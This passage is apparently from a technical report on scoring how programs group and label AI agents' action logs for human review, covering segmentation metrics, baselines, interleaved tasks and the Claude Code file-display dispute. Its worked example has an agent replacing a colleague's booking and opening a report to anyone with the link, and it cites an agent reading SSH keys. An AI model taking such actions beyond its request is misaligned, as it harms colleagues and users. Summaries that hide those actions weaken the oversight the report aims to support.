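Exact F1 ranks the finer grouping first, but every measure that gives credit for near misses ranks the shifted one first. Only the measures based on matched boundaries or steps distinguish the automatic grouping from the finer one.

Fournier also compared the measures on *The Moonstone*, a novel that student annotators had divided into topics. He scored three segmentation programs, a random segmenter and a human annotator. Under WindowDiff and *S*, all three programs scored between the random segmenter and the human. Under Boundary Similarity, the human scored 0.53 and the random segmenter 0.26. Only one program, BayesSeg, was clearly above random, at 0.37, while the other two scored 0.29 and 0.25. One of those two, APS, had a precision of 0.68, almost as high as the human's, but it found only about a third of the boundaries, fewer than the random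 segmenter did. Developers had tuned these programs with WindowDiff, and Fournier concluded that WindowDiff favours programs that mark few boundaries.

That bias is a problem when summarizing action logs, because a program that places few boundaries puts unrelated events under one label. Even so, *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), a survey, found that most papers use *P*ₖ, WindowDiff or F1 rather than *B*. It recommends trying newer measures such as *B*, but its own comparison of systems uses *P*ₖ.

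### Event-by-event scores on action logs

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues used none of these measures to evaluate MAP. They checked whether MAP and the annotator had given each event the same label, and for methods the labels matched on 79.5% of events on average. This score is easy to calculate, but it depends on how long the affected steps are. If the labels otherwise agree, the automatic grouping of the example log is wrong only at events 5 and 6, so it scores 14 out of 16, or 88%, although it missed half the boundaries. But in a log with long steps, one misplaced boundary can cause many consecutive events to be counted as errors.

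Of the method errors that the researchers inspected by hand, 38.2% came from shifted boundaries, 36.8% from merged steps and 18.4% from split steps. Someone choosing a program for user-facing summaries would want to know that merges were twice as common as splits, but the 79.5% figure doesn't show this. Boundary precision and recall would have shown whether MAP tended to merge or split steps across all 30 logs, without inspection by hand.

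### Baselines

A score of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing what a program with no understanding of the task would score. Beeferman and colleagues set their window to half the average segment length partly for this reason. With that window, placing boundaries everywhere, nowhere, at random or at regular intervals gives a *P*ₖ of about one half on a long text. The approximation is rough on a short log. On the example log, placing no boundaries gives 0.57, and placing one after every event gives 0.43. These baselines don't share a common score on the other measures, so the evaluator has to run them and report their scores beside the program's.

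| Grouping | F1, exact | F1, within one event | WindowDiff | Boundary Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log as one step | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Each event as its own step | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| New step every three events | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| New step at each application switch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Automatic grouping | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Cutting every three events, without looking at the log, scores much higher than the automatic grouping on F1 with a tolerance of one event. The reference steps average 3.2 events, so a regular cut is rarely more than one event away from a true boundary. Regular cuts also score higher on Boundary Similarity if near misses get half the penalty of full misses, but with the full penalty their score drops to 0.40, below that of the automatic grouping. A tolerance of one event is more reasonable on logs like those of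 *OSWorld-Pro*, where a subgoal takes about six events, but even there, comparing against regular cuts would show whether the tolerance is too generous.

The application-switch rule matches the reference perfectly. It needs only the name of the application at each event, and it scores better than the automatic grouping on every measure. This is partly because the example is simple, and all of Annotator 1's boundaries happen to fall where the agent changed application. In other logs, the rule would miss changes of purpose within one application and wrongly split a single step that copies figures from a spreadsheet into a message. But it is a strong baseline on real logs too, because the people in Iqbal and Bailey's study also tended to mark boundaries at application switches.

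Some references favour this rule by construction. MAP's codebook starts a new step whenever the active interface changes, so nearly every boundary that the rule proposes will count as correct, and only its recall is informative. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, built a benchmark partly from the phone logs of 90 people, who typed a short statement of what they were doing when the recording software detected a change of app. Because these boundaries were collected at app changes, a program that scores well against them may have learned little more than to detect those changes.

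An evaluator can get around this by also calculating recall using only the reference boundaries that fall within a single application. The switch rule scores 0 on these by definition, so any that a program finds come from something other than that rule. The example log has no such boundaries, so an evaluator would want to add logs in which the agent does several things in one application.

Baselines show the low end of the scale, and people's agreement with each other shows what a good score would be. Fournier's human annotator reached a *B* of only 0.53 on the novel, so a program scoring 0.50 there would be doing very well. On the example log, the first three annotators average a *B* of 0.75 with each other, and the automatic grouping averages 0.38 with them. Fournier and Inkpen suggest a similar test: calculate agreement among the annotators, add the program as another annotator, and see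 how far the figure drops. Here it drops from 0.75 to 0.56. *S* and *B* suit this comparison because neither needs one grouping to be the reference. *P*ₖ and WindowDiff base their window size on the reference, so swapping the two groupings can change the score.

### Events that matter more than others

All of these measures treat events as interchangeable. Suppose one program reproduces the reference but adds a boundary after event 2, between going to Thursday and clicking 15:00. Another adds a boundary after event 7 instead, which puts replacing the colleague's booking and saving in a short step of their own. The first boundary is useless, but the second gives the replacement a line in the summary, where a label could mention it. Both programs have a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.0, a WindowDiff of 0.14 and a *B* of 0.80. The application-switch rule scores perfectly even though it leaves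 event 8, the replacement, in the middle of a booking step.

An evaluator can leave the boundary scores alone and use the column in which annotators flagged consequential actions. For each flagged event, the evaluator lists the label of the automatic step that contains it. This is simpler than giving boundaries around consequential actions more weight, because the size of the weight would be arbitrary and the score would again mix two judgements that the codebook had kept apart.

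Precision and recall should come first when scoring boundaries, pooled over all logs and calculated both with exact matching and with a tolerance of one event. Exact-segment accuracy is a useful addition for readers who think in terms of steps. Boundary Similarity is the best of these measures for ranking several programs by one number, because it separates missed, extra and shifted boundaries even when steps are short. WindowDiff is worth including when earlier work used it, with the window and rounding rule stated. If tasks may have gaps, none of these measures show whether the separated pieces of a task were grouped together. The Adjusted Rand Index is a better choice in that case because it compares how events are grouped, regardless of their order.

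All of these scores should appear next to those of the application-switch rule, cuts at regular intervals and a second human annotator. On the example log, the comparison would show that the automatic grouping does worse than the application-switch rule, which reads only application names.

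## Telling too many steps from too few

Unlike WindowDiff, boundary precision and recall show whether a program cuts a log too finely or too coarsely, but they don't show how much either error affects a reader. Cutting too finely (over-segmentation) makes the list longer. The finer grouping of the example log has seven steps, and a program that labels steps by purpose would probably write "Booked Room 4B" three times and "Shared the report with Dana" twice. A reader may wonder whether the agent booked the room three times, and will start to skim if the whole list is like this, but can easily join two similar lines.

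A merge (under-segmentation) is harder for a reader to repair than a split, because the program has to put one label on different events, and any label it picks leaves some of them out. A reader who sees "Booked Room 4B" can't tell that the agent also searched for a report.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues measured this loss of detail while testing whether researchers could share logs without revealing who had made them. They tried to predict which of 18 sources, 16 people and two agents, had produced each log. The predictions were right 43.3% of the time using MAP's labels for functions and consequences, but only 13.0% of the time using its methods, which cover whole steps. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. For the two agents, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 20.0%. Losing this detail helps privacy, but it also makes it harder for a user to see how an agent did a task. In one case, three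 people who used screen readers converted a file in 42, 70 and 100 actions, and MAP gave all three the same method.

### Counting merges and splits

The quickest check is to divide the number of automatic steps by the number of reference steps. The ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, for the automatic grouping and 7/5, or 1.4, for the finer one. However, opposite errors can cancel. For example, a mixed grouping with boundaries after events 2, 9, 11 and 13 merges the search for the report into the booking and splits the sharing dialog in two, but its ratio is 1.0 because it has five steps, like the reference.

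Counting shifts, merges and splits separately is safer. The first step is to pair automatic boundaries with reference boundaries in the same place or one event away, one to one and closest first. A pair one event apart is a shift, an unpaired reference boundary is a merge, and an unpaired automatic boundary is a split. Merges lower recall and splits lower precision when these are computed with a tolerance, but the counts are easier to explain, and a shift no longer looks like one merge and one split.

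Researchers who divide videos into labelled actions have a similar problem. Their usual score, the share of frames labelled correctly, barely drops when a program mislabels a few frames in the middle of an action, even though this splits one action into three. They therefore also use two scores that compare whole segments.

The edit score compares only the order of the labels, not where the boundaries fall. It counts how many labels one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the program's list into the reference list, divides that by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. With short labels, the reference for the example log is "book, find, book, share, send" and the automatic grouping is "book, share, send". The automatic grouping needs two insertions, so it scores 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. The shifted grouping has the same labels in the same order as the reference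 and therefore scores 1.0. It would still do so if its late boundary came after event 12, which would put the change of access inside the booking.

The standard calculation needs one adjustment for logs. It joins neighbouring frames with the same label because, in video, they belong to the same segment. On the finer grouping, this would remove both splits and give a perfect score, even though repeated labels are the usual sign of over-segmentation. If the evaluator leaves the repeats in, the score is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71.

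Overlap F1 checks whether the steps cover the right events. An automatic step counts as correct if it has the same label as a reference step and overlaps it enough, where the overlap is the number of events in both steps divided by the number in either. Each reference step can match only one automatic step. The usual thresholds are 10%, 25% and 50%. The long automatic booking step shares four of nine events with the first reference step, or 44%, so it is wrong at a threshold of 50%, where F1 is 0.50, and correct at 25%, where F1 is 0.75. Because a step that has absorbed two others can count as correct at a low threshold, 50% is the better choice if merges are the main worry.

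| Grouping | Steps / reference steps | Merges | Splits | Shifts | Edit score | Overlap F1 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (9, 13) | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Finer (2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13) | 1.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Shifted (4, 6, 10, 13) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed (2, 9, 11, 13) | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Neither video score shows whether a grouping has too many steps or too few. The automatic and mixed groupings have the same edit score, although one only merges steps and the other also splits them. Both scores also require the program and the annotators to choose labels from one list, so they suit MAP's methods better than they suit freely worded labels. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compare different people's logs with a method related to the edit score, which aligns two sequences of labels and shows what one adds or omits. They didn't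 use it to compare MAP's steps with their annotator's, which would have shown the steps that MAP left out.

### MAP's errors at the level of methods

MAP's average agreement with its annotator on methods conceals large differences between the sources of the logs.

| Source of the logs | Logs | Events | Mean agreement on method (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11y-CUA, sighted people | 10 | 534 | 82.6% (22.4) |
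| A11y-CUA, blind people | 5 | 324 | 81.6% (29.3) |
| A11y-CUA, agent | 5 | 308 | 93.0% (10.1) |
| AgentSynth, agents | 5 | 978 | 63.4% (39.8) |
| AgentNet, people | 5 | 198 | 73.9% (41.7) |
| All | 30 | 2,342 | 79.5% (28.8) |

The 79.5% is an average of 30 per-log figures, so a log of 40 events counts as much as one of 200. The AgentSynth logs, on which MAP did worst, contain 42% of the events but make up only a sixth of the average. Results also varied widely between logs. For five logs to average 73.9% with a standard deviation of 41.7, MAP must have matched the annotator on almost no events in one of them. This can easily happen in a log with few steps, where one wrong label covers most of the events.

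Elsewhere in the evaluation, about 37% of all events have a step-level error, well above the 20.5% that the average implies. Averaging by log probably explains part of the gap, and the higher figure may also include errors in the container. Step-level errors were about as common on events whose target or consequence MAP had misidentified (36.2%) as on events it had identified correctly (37.3%), so recognizing individual clicks more accurately would probably do little to reduce them.

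Of the 136 errors the researchers inspected by hand, 52 were shifted boundaries, 50 were merges, 25 were splits and 9 were wrong labels on correctly bounded steps.

The count of splits may be too low. If the researchers found these errors by comparing labels event by event, a split shows up only when its two halves are labeled with different methods. When MAP cuts an editing step in two and labels both halves "edit", every event still matches. The comparison would also miss a merge of two "open" steps, but it probably misses more splits, since splits so often produce repeated labels. MAP's bias toward merging may therefore be weaker than the two-to-one ratio suggests.

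### When a difference of grain is no excuse

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues argue that these disagreements more often reflect differences in how finely the log is divided than confusion between unrelated methods. In their example, someone opens a browser, dismisses it, switches to another browser and then searches. One could reasonably divide this into several procedures, but MAP made it one search step, which omits detail without being false.

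A difference in level of detail doesn't explain shifted boundaries, the largest group of errors, because every boundary in a coarser grouping should also appear in a finer one. Some shifts are excusable because an event such as opening a "Save As" dialog could belong to either step, but the evaluator has to establish that case by case.

MAP's instructions had also specified how finely to divide the log, including starting a new step whenever the application changed. Switching browsers is such a change, so MAP seems to have broken this rule in the researchers' own example.

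Grain is also a poor explanation for disagreements when a program is inconsistent. MAP merged steps in some places and split them in others, so no single change of grain would make it match the annotator. By contrast, if a program is always coarser than the annotators, the evaluator can score it against a coarser reference, and its users will get used to short lists.

A merge is harmless only if one accurate label can cover everything in the step. "Searched the web" roughly covers opening and closing a browser on the way. But a label for events 1–9 of the example log would have to be something like "booked Room 4B and looked for the Q3 report". If an accurate label has to join two unrelated things with "and", the program has merged two steps that should be separate.

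### Claude Code and "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, users of Claude Code objected publicly when its display became less detailed. According to *Suppression idiote d'informations précieuses* (2026), an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, version 2.1.20 replaced the names of the files the agent read, and the number of lines it read from each, with summaries such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". Anthropic (2026) dates this version to 27 January in its changelog. The entry mentions that the collapsed lines now change from "Reading" to "Read" when the work finishes, but not that the file names were removed.

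Developers said they wanted the names back so they could see at once when the agent was working from the wrong files and interrupt it before it used up more paid tokens. They also wanted to notice if it opened a file of passwords, and to be able to scroll back later to check what it had done. By 16 February the British technology site The Register was covering the dispute under the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*.

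Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, first replied on GitHub that the shorter display would let people concentrate on what he thought mattered, the code changes and command output. He asked them to try it for a few days. On Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, he explained that the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds at launch but now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and that users complained of too much output. He added that terminals have little room and a single font size, and that some are slow. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and he said most users preferred it, though it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

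The replies were mostly critical. One developer asked what anyone could do with the information that the agent had read four files, and thought a spinner would be as useful. Another, btown, wanted to see the file names only for the first few seconds, to check that the agent was in the right part of a large codebase before turning to other work. A third, espeed, had noticed the agent reading SSH keys, which give access to other machines, only because the file name was on the screen. Someone answered, correctly, that a person who relies on spotting one line in a long output was never secure, but another reply pointed out that hiding the line guarantees nobody will spot it.

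The most specific objection came from ctoth, a screen-reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company. Sighted users can skip over text, but ctoth hears every line in order. ctoth's complaint was that users now had to choose between no information and all of it, while the old display had given a usable amount by including names and search patterns in the line.

Anthropic kept the collapsed lines as the default but changed verbose mode, which used to show nearly everything and now adds little more than the file names. Users can open the fuller record with a keyboard shortcut. The change annoyed people who had relied on the old verbose mode, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. Version 2.1.45, of 17 February, shows the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent is working on it. Once the agent finishes, the default display again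 shows only a count.

By spring, Claude Code also had an optional "focus" setting that shows only final results, as thezvi noted in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8* (2026). The releases from 30 October to 10 November 2026 made no further change to the collapsed lines.

This dispute was only partly about where steps begin and end. "Read 3 files" merges three events of the same kind under a true label, which is the mildest sort of merge. The main problem was that the label left out the file names, which Anthropic could have printed on the same line. Adding the names would not change any of the measures above, because the number of steps would stay the same. An evaluator should therefore also check whether a label keeps the names a reader needs.

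### Choosing a grain

Part of Cherny's case for a coarser default is that agents' runs are becoming more correct on average, so there is less to check. But the average matters less than the cost of missing the rare bad event. Showing an event on its own line is worthwhile if

*p* × *C* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an event of this kind is unwanted, *C* is the loss if nobody notices, and *c* is the cost of reading one more line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line takes two seconds to read and that an unnoticed deletion of a colleague's booking costs half an hour of apologies and rearranging. The line is then worth showing if more than one in 900 such deletions is unwanted. The click on 15:00 doesn't need a line, because the booking itself would show a wrong time. Better models reduce *p*, but *C* stays the same, and for an event that deletes, sends or pays it can be very large.

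The formula has a limit because *c* isn't constant. Each added line makes a reader slightly less likely to read the others, so a program that gives a line to everything that passes the test may produce a list nobody reads. The level of detail should therefore vary within a summary. In the example log, events 1–4 can share a line, while the deletion at event 8 and the access change at event 12 should each have their own.

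When the reader needs the information also matters. Reading the wrong file does little damage in itself, but the waste grows the longer the agent continues. Showing the current file name under the summary line suits someone who is watching and might interrupt, but someone who checks the work an hour later needs the names to stay visible.

Merging does less harm when readers can open a step to see its details, but only for events that can wait until someone asks. ctoth's complaint shows why there should be a middle level between the closed line and the full record. The closed line also has to include enough to give a reader a reason to open it. If two programs make about as many errors, the one that tends to split steps is usually the safer choice, because an interface can hide extra steps but can't add a boundary where the program found none.

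For some decisions, nothing should be folded. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the Claude Code screen that lists recently blocked actions so that users can now approve an action only if they can read it in full. This applies even when the terminal window is too short to show it all.

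## Separating interleaved tasks that a grouping has merged

The example log contains two interleaved tasks: booking the room (events 1–4 and 7–9) and delivering the Q3 report (events 5–6 and 10–16). Adding boundaries after events 4 and 6 would separate the search for the report from "Booked Room 4B", but a reader would still have to work out that the search belongs with the sharing dialog at event 10 and that events 7–9 finish the booking started in events 1–4.

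### The contiguity assumption

Most grouping programs cannot put events 5 and 6 in the right task because they make the contiguity assumption, treating every task as an unbroken run of events. Rebmann and van der Aa (2024) state in *Recognizing task-level events from user interaction data* that their program assumes a user finishes one task before starting the next. They acknowledge that office workers often don't, and write that every method then available for finding tasks without labelled examples or task models had the same limitation.

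Assuming that each task is an unbroken run of events makes the problem far smaller. The only choice is then whether to cut at each of the fifteen gaps between events in the example log, which allows 32,768 groupings. If any event may belong with any other, there are about 10.5 billion. A program that allows interrupted tasks also has to keep a record of every earlier task and check whether work on it has resumed. Rebmann and van der Aa's program processes events as they arrive and holds at most 250 of them. Once it marks a task as finished, it reports the task and drops its events, so it can't reopen the task later.

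Logs are of little help in separating merged tasks because click data usually has no field that links an event to a particular piece of work. *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (2022) describes this as a fundamental challenge for analysing click data.

The assumption fails whenever a person multitasks. Jiang and colleagues found task switching in 61% of their 38 recorded sessions, although each session was supposed to cover a single assigned task. It also fails when an agent does several things at once, by issuing commands in parallel or handing parts of the job to other agents (sub-agents). A log sorted by time then places unrelated events side by side. If two sub-agents had booked the room and sent the report simultaneously, the sixteen events of the example log could have been split into as many as fifteen alternating runs.

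If a log records which sub-agent produced each event, a program can sort by sub-agent first. This separates the sub-agents but not always the tasks, because one sub-agent may work on two tasks and two may share one. Parallel commands cause a further problem if the log doesn't link each result to its command. Jiang and colleagues paired them by position. When a burst of commands returned fewer results than commands, they treated the earliest commands as having no output and matched the rest in order. If the last of three commands was the only one without output, this rule gets all three wrong.

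### Two repairs

One repair keeps every step unbroken, cuts at each switch and tags each step with its task. The example log then becomes five steps.

| Events | Step | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Chose Room 4B for Thursday at 15:00 | Room booking |
| 5–6 | Searched for the Q3 report | Report |
| 7–9 | Replaced a colleague's booking and saved | Room booking |
| 10–13 | Opened the report to anyone with the link | Report |
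| 14–16 | Emailed Dana the link | Report |

The other repair allows one task to include separate runs of events. The summary then has two entries, one for the room booking and one for the report. This summary is shorter and matches the request, so this repair is better when parallel work would otherwise fill the list with fragments.

But separating the tasks hides the order of events across them. In the example, the agent left the calendar before saving the booking and found on its return that the room was taken. Someone else may have booked it during the detour. A reader who sees events 1–4 and 7–9 as one piece of work would have no reason to suspect this. Order matters even more if an agent reads a confidential file for one task and then writes an email for another.

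If a program stores the tagged steps, an interface can sort them by time or by task. The view by time can't be rebuilt if the program stores only the tasks and discards the order of the runs.

### The Adjusted Rand Index

An evaluator can score the assignment of events to tasks by checking, for each pair of events, whether the reference puts them in the same task and whether the program does. Task names don't affect the score.

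The 16 events in the example log form 120 pairs. The reference tasks contain 7 and 9 events, so 21 + 36 = 57 pairs belong together. The automatic grouping has no task names, so the evaluator first has to decide which of its steps form a task. The last two steps both deliver the report, so they count as one task. This makes the tasks {1–9} and {10–16}, which also give 57 pairs. The two groupings share 43 pairs: 21 within the booking, 21 within events 10–16, and the pair of events 5 and 6.

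They also both keep 49 pairs apart, so they match on 92 of the 120 pairs, or 77%. This is the plain Rand index, which Rebmann and van der Aa used to check how well their program sorted tasks into types. Poor groupings can get misleadingly high scores on it. Putting the whole log into one task would still match on 57 pairs, or 48%.

The Adjusted Rand Index removes the agreement that chance would produce. If one dealt the events at random into groups of the same sizes, the expected number of shared pairs would be 57 × 57 / 120, or 27.1. The index is then

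ARI = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (average of the two totals − expected pairs)

which here is (43 − 27.1) / (57 − 27.1), or 0.53. A perfect assignment scores 1, and an assignment no better than chance scores about 0.

| Assignment of the example log | Pairs treated alike (of 120) | Adjusted Rand Index |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic: {1–9}, {10–16} | 92 | 0.53 |
| Right cuts, no links: {1–4}, {5–6}, {7–9}, {10–16} | 94 | 0.56 |
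| One task per application: {1–4, 7–9}, {5–6, 10–13}, {14–16} | 102 | 0.69 |
| Whole log as one task | 57 | 0 |
| Each event as its own task | 63 | 0 |

Splitting a merged group in the right places without linking the pieces that belong to the same task raises the index only from 0.53 to 0.56. The split replaces a wrong merge with missing links, and both errors lower the index. Assigning events to tasks by application name scores higher than the merged or the split grouping, so any comparison should include this rule as a baseline.

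The index is less sensitive to errors in small tasks, because long tasks contribute most of the pairs. Suppose a log contains two tasks of 100 events and one of 5, and a program puts the 5 events into one of the long tasks. The index is still 0.95, although one of the three tasks is missing from the summary, so it helps to also report how many reference tasks each program lost.

Every event must also belong to exactly one task. If the agent had logged in once at the start, that login would have served both the booking and the report. Annotators can mark such events as shared, and the evaluator can leave them out of the calculation.

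### Interleaved routines in office software

Interleaving came up early in research on robotic process automation, which builds software to repeat office routines such as copying spreadsheet rows into a web form. In *Exploring the Challenge of Automated Segmentation in Robotic Process Automation*, Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella (2021) listed ten ways in which routines can mix in a log and checked twelve published methods against them. Nine methods needed routines to run without interruption, and two could partly separate interleaved runs. Only one, the researchers' own, separated them fully when the routines had no actions in common. It needs to know the structure of each routine in advance, so it can't be used for an agent's one-off work. They found no method that properly handled actions shared by several routines. They based their ratings on what each paper reported and didn't run the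 methods themselves.

In *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020) tested a method that needs no such knowledge. It records which kinds of event follow which, and treats a jump back to an earlier kind of event as the start of a new run. They recorded fifty transfers of student records and fifty reimbursement requests. When all the runs of one task came before those of the other, the method found 100 segments, with an average edit distance of 0.078 from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. When they interleaved the runs of the two tasks, it found 50 segments, and the average edit distance rose to 0.331.

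The method failed to separate the two tasks at all, although that second score looks like a partial success. A student record took about 31 events and a reimbursement about 62, so a segment that merged one of each would differ from the reimbursement alone by 31 of 93 events, or 0.33. The score compares each segment that the method found with its closest match, so the fifty missing segments did not affect it.

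The failure is worse than the word "interleaved" suggests, because the two kinds of task alternated but each run was unbroken. A method that looks for repetition can easily group two tasks that always occur together as one longer routine.

Leno and colleagues also tried two logs from university employees who processed scholarship applications in their usual way. The method recovered five variants of the routines from one log, and the employee confirmed them. It recovered nothing correct from the other log, because that employee kept several worksheets open and switched between them just to look at them. A window switch is therefore weak evidence that the task has changed. After tagging, a grouping program should rejoin neighbouring steps with the same tag unless they need separate lines.

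Names are better evidence than repetition. Rebmann and van der Aa's program looks for objects such as a particular order or customer, and links tasks that concern the same one. It found these objects with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 on two logs. On a third it found none, because the log contained none. Some errors were trivial, such as missing "address" because the word can also be a verb. Rebmann and van der Aa suggested that names might also help to connect events that aren't neighbours, but thought that interleaving would need entirely new ideas as well.

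### How Task Model Induction assigns steps to tasks

Two years later, Jiang and colleagues used names in this way in Task Model Induction. Their method first separates the tasks, in four stages, and then builds a model of how each task was done. Nobody has run it on the example log, so the results below are only what it might plausibly produce.

A vision-language model first describes each event from the screenshots before and after it. It names the application and the item that the event affected, and copies the visible text. The model is instructed to describe only the local operation, such as pressing a particular button, and to write "not sure" where the evidence is insufficient. For event 6, it would report a search for "Q3 report" in Files without mentioning Dana.

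A language model then groups the events at two levels. A small action is a group of events that together make one meaningful change to a file or other item. The model finds small actions by working backward through the log, because only later events confirm that a change is complete. An activity is a group of small actions that serve one local objective. The model finds activities by working forward, because what came before an objective shows where it starts. The example log might yield five activities with the same boundaries as the five steps in the table of repairs.

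The third stage no longer assumes that a task's events are contiguous. The method goes through the activities in order and compares each with a profile of every task found so far, which holds a short summary and a few identifiers, such as project names, files and people. The activity joins the closest task or starts a new one, and the method updates that task's profile. Events 1–4 would start a task with the identifier "Room 4B", and events 5–6 would start another with "Q3 report". When the calendar reappears at event 7, the method would use "Room 4B" to match it to the first task. A profile can also include different names for the same thing. In one recorded session, a website appeared both as a code folder called "study-frontend" and under an unrelated web address. The instructions assign a message to the task it is about, so events 14–16 would join the report task instead of forming a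 task called "email".

Finally, the model reviews all the tasks and merges those with the same objective, since a long interruption may have led it to open a second task for the same work. In this pass, the model is instructed to prefer a compact set of tasks, and it may absorb a small one-off task into a larger one nearby. This is sensible for describing how people work, but in a summary used to oversee an agent, it could hide a small task the user never asked for.

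Unlike tasks, each small action and each activity must be an unbroken run of events, and no later stage divides them. If the model had put events 4–6 into one activity, all three would go to the same task. Jiang and colleagues attribute failures in about 6% of the objectives in their finished task models to errors in these groupings, mainly activities that mixed two intentions. For coding agents, they skip both grouping levels and treat each command with its result as one activity, so parallel commands can go to different tasks.

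### The shuffled-session test

To test the separation, Jiang and colleagues built logs in which they knew which task each action belonged to. They took between 2 and 15 recorded sessions, each on a different task, cut each session into 2, 3 or 4 pieces at random points, and shuffled all the pieces together. They made three logs for each combination of session count and piece count, 126 in total.

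| Pieces per session | Adjusted Rand Index | Mean error in the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.974 | 0.48 |

This is a strong result, and it didn't get much worse with more tasks. The lowest average index for any combination was 0.902, with three sessions in four pieces. Jiang and colleagues write that the error in the number of tasks stays below 1 in all conditions. That holds for the averages in the table but not for every combination, since the error reached 2.33 with thirteen sessions in three pieces. They give no score for a simpler method on the same logs, so we can't tell how much of the 0.974 comes from the task profiles.

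In their error analysis, Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the boundaries the method predicted and judged the task labels around them. They mention 1,107 labels, but the counts they list add up to 1,000. Of these, 871 were correct or showed no failure of interest. The largest group of errors, 68, were phases of a task that the method treated as separate tasks, such as cleaning data before analysing it. About a third of the 68 came from people who turned to personal business while recording. Jiang and colleagues call these cases unresolvable, but a reader would want personal browsing listed separately, so the reference seems to be wrong here, not the method. Another 25 errors came from the recording software, whose start-up and screenshot operations formed spurious tasks.

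The 24 errors from shared workspaces are more worrying for anyone who summarizes logs, because they put one task's events under another's label. They occurred when two tasks used the same notebook or design program and their activities looked alike. Such errors were rare in the test, but their frequency depends on how often the tasks in a log share files.

### Shuffled sessions and real work

In the shuffled logs, 96.7% of task pairs had an application in common, and 70.4% still did after Jiang and colleagues excluded browsers and system tools, so the application-name rule would probably do badly. They also write that 88.9% of the pairs came from the same professional field, but with fifteen tasks in five fields, at most about half could. The figure matches the share of logs that contain at least one such pair, 112 of 126. The index was 0.973 in those 112 logs and 0.984 in the other fourteen.

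Sharing an application is a much weaker overlap than sharing a file, though. The sessions were separate recordings of separate assignments, so most of them presumably had their own documents and names, which the task profiles rely on. But one person's tasks on one afternoon often involve the same colleague and the same folder. If the room in the example log were for a meeting with Dana about the Q3 report, both profiles would include "Dana" and "Q3 report", and there would arguably be only one task.

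The pieces were also long, since each had to contain at least ten activities and an activity may consist of several small actions. When people switched tasks in the original sessions, the median detour lasted only five small actions, and the agent's detour at events 5 and 6 lasted two events. The grouping is most likely to merge brief detours like these into a neighbouring activity, where the later stages can't recover them.

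Shuffling also makes some logs easier than intended. Two sessions cut into two pieces each can be arranged in six ways, and two of those put the pieces of each session side by side, with no interleaving. Jiang and colleagues don't mention excluding such arrangements. The shuffled logs may also be harder to separate than logs of real work, because shuffling can put the end of a task before its beginning and removes the moment when a person decides to switch.

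Jiang and colleagues had a language model judge the finished task models on the original, unshuffled sessions. Where people switched tasks, the judge accepted 71.1% of the step descriptions and 67.4% of the boundaries, compared with 79.9% and 79.0% on stretches without detours or corrections. These figures cover the whole method, so they don't isolate errors in assigning activities to tasks, but they suggest that real switching does more harm than the index of 0.974 implies. The shuffled test used only recordings of people, so it doesn't cover agents that work on several tasks in parallel.

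An evaluator can build a harder test for agents by writing requests that combine easily confused tasks. For example, a request could ask an agent to send Dana the Q3 report and add Dana's comments to the Q2 report. Both tasks involve the same person, the same application and files with similar names. People would still have to tag the events, but they would know from the request which tasks to look for. Some requests should include a quick lookup in the middle of longer work, because the Adjusted Rand Index barely falls when a grouping loses a short task.

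Readers who did the work themselves can correct the tags by hand. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe OneTrace, a tool that gathers histories from several applications and lets users group the events they consider part of the same activity. Someone reviewing an agent's run hasn't seen the events before and can't tag them from memory. As a compromise, the program can mark the steps it assigned with low confidence, so that the reader has to check only those.

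## When a label names the usual purpose instead of the actual one

A program can place every boundary correctly and assign every event to the right task, yet still write a false label. In the example log, "Shared the report with Dana" covers the right events, 10–13, but describes what people usually do in a sharing dialog. The agent made the report available to anyone with the link and gave Dana no access of her own.

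### How a plausible but wrong purpose arises

The same events often fit several purposes. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to infer users' goals from recorded clicks, gives the example of someone who picks a flight. The clicks are the same whether the person chose it for its price or its departure time. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 54 beginners who thought aloud while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel. It notes that someone who presses undo repeatedly may be confused or may be refining the work. Eight AI models were given the screen recordings without the voices and had to identify which of nine states a person was in, such as exploring or frustrated. They reached only 44.6% accuracy.

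When the events leave the purpose open, a language model tends to write the one that most often goes with such events. Researchers sometimes ask for this. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) acknowledges that one run can fulfil several intents and expects a model to give the most likely one in the dataset. This is sensible for guessing what a person wanted, because it is right most often, but it works badly for checking an agent. Most people who type a colleague's address into a sharing dialog do share the file, so the label "share the file with a colleague" would be right for nearly every log except the ones a reviewer needs to find. The risk is probably greatest when the model knows little about the software. WorkflowView, the system in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026), prompts a language model to infer intent from logs with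 few or no examples, so the model has to rely mostly on general knowledge of what such events lead to.

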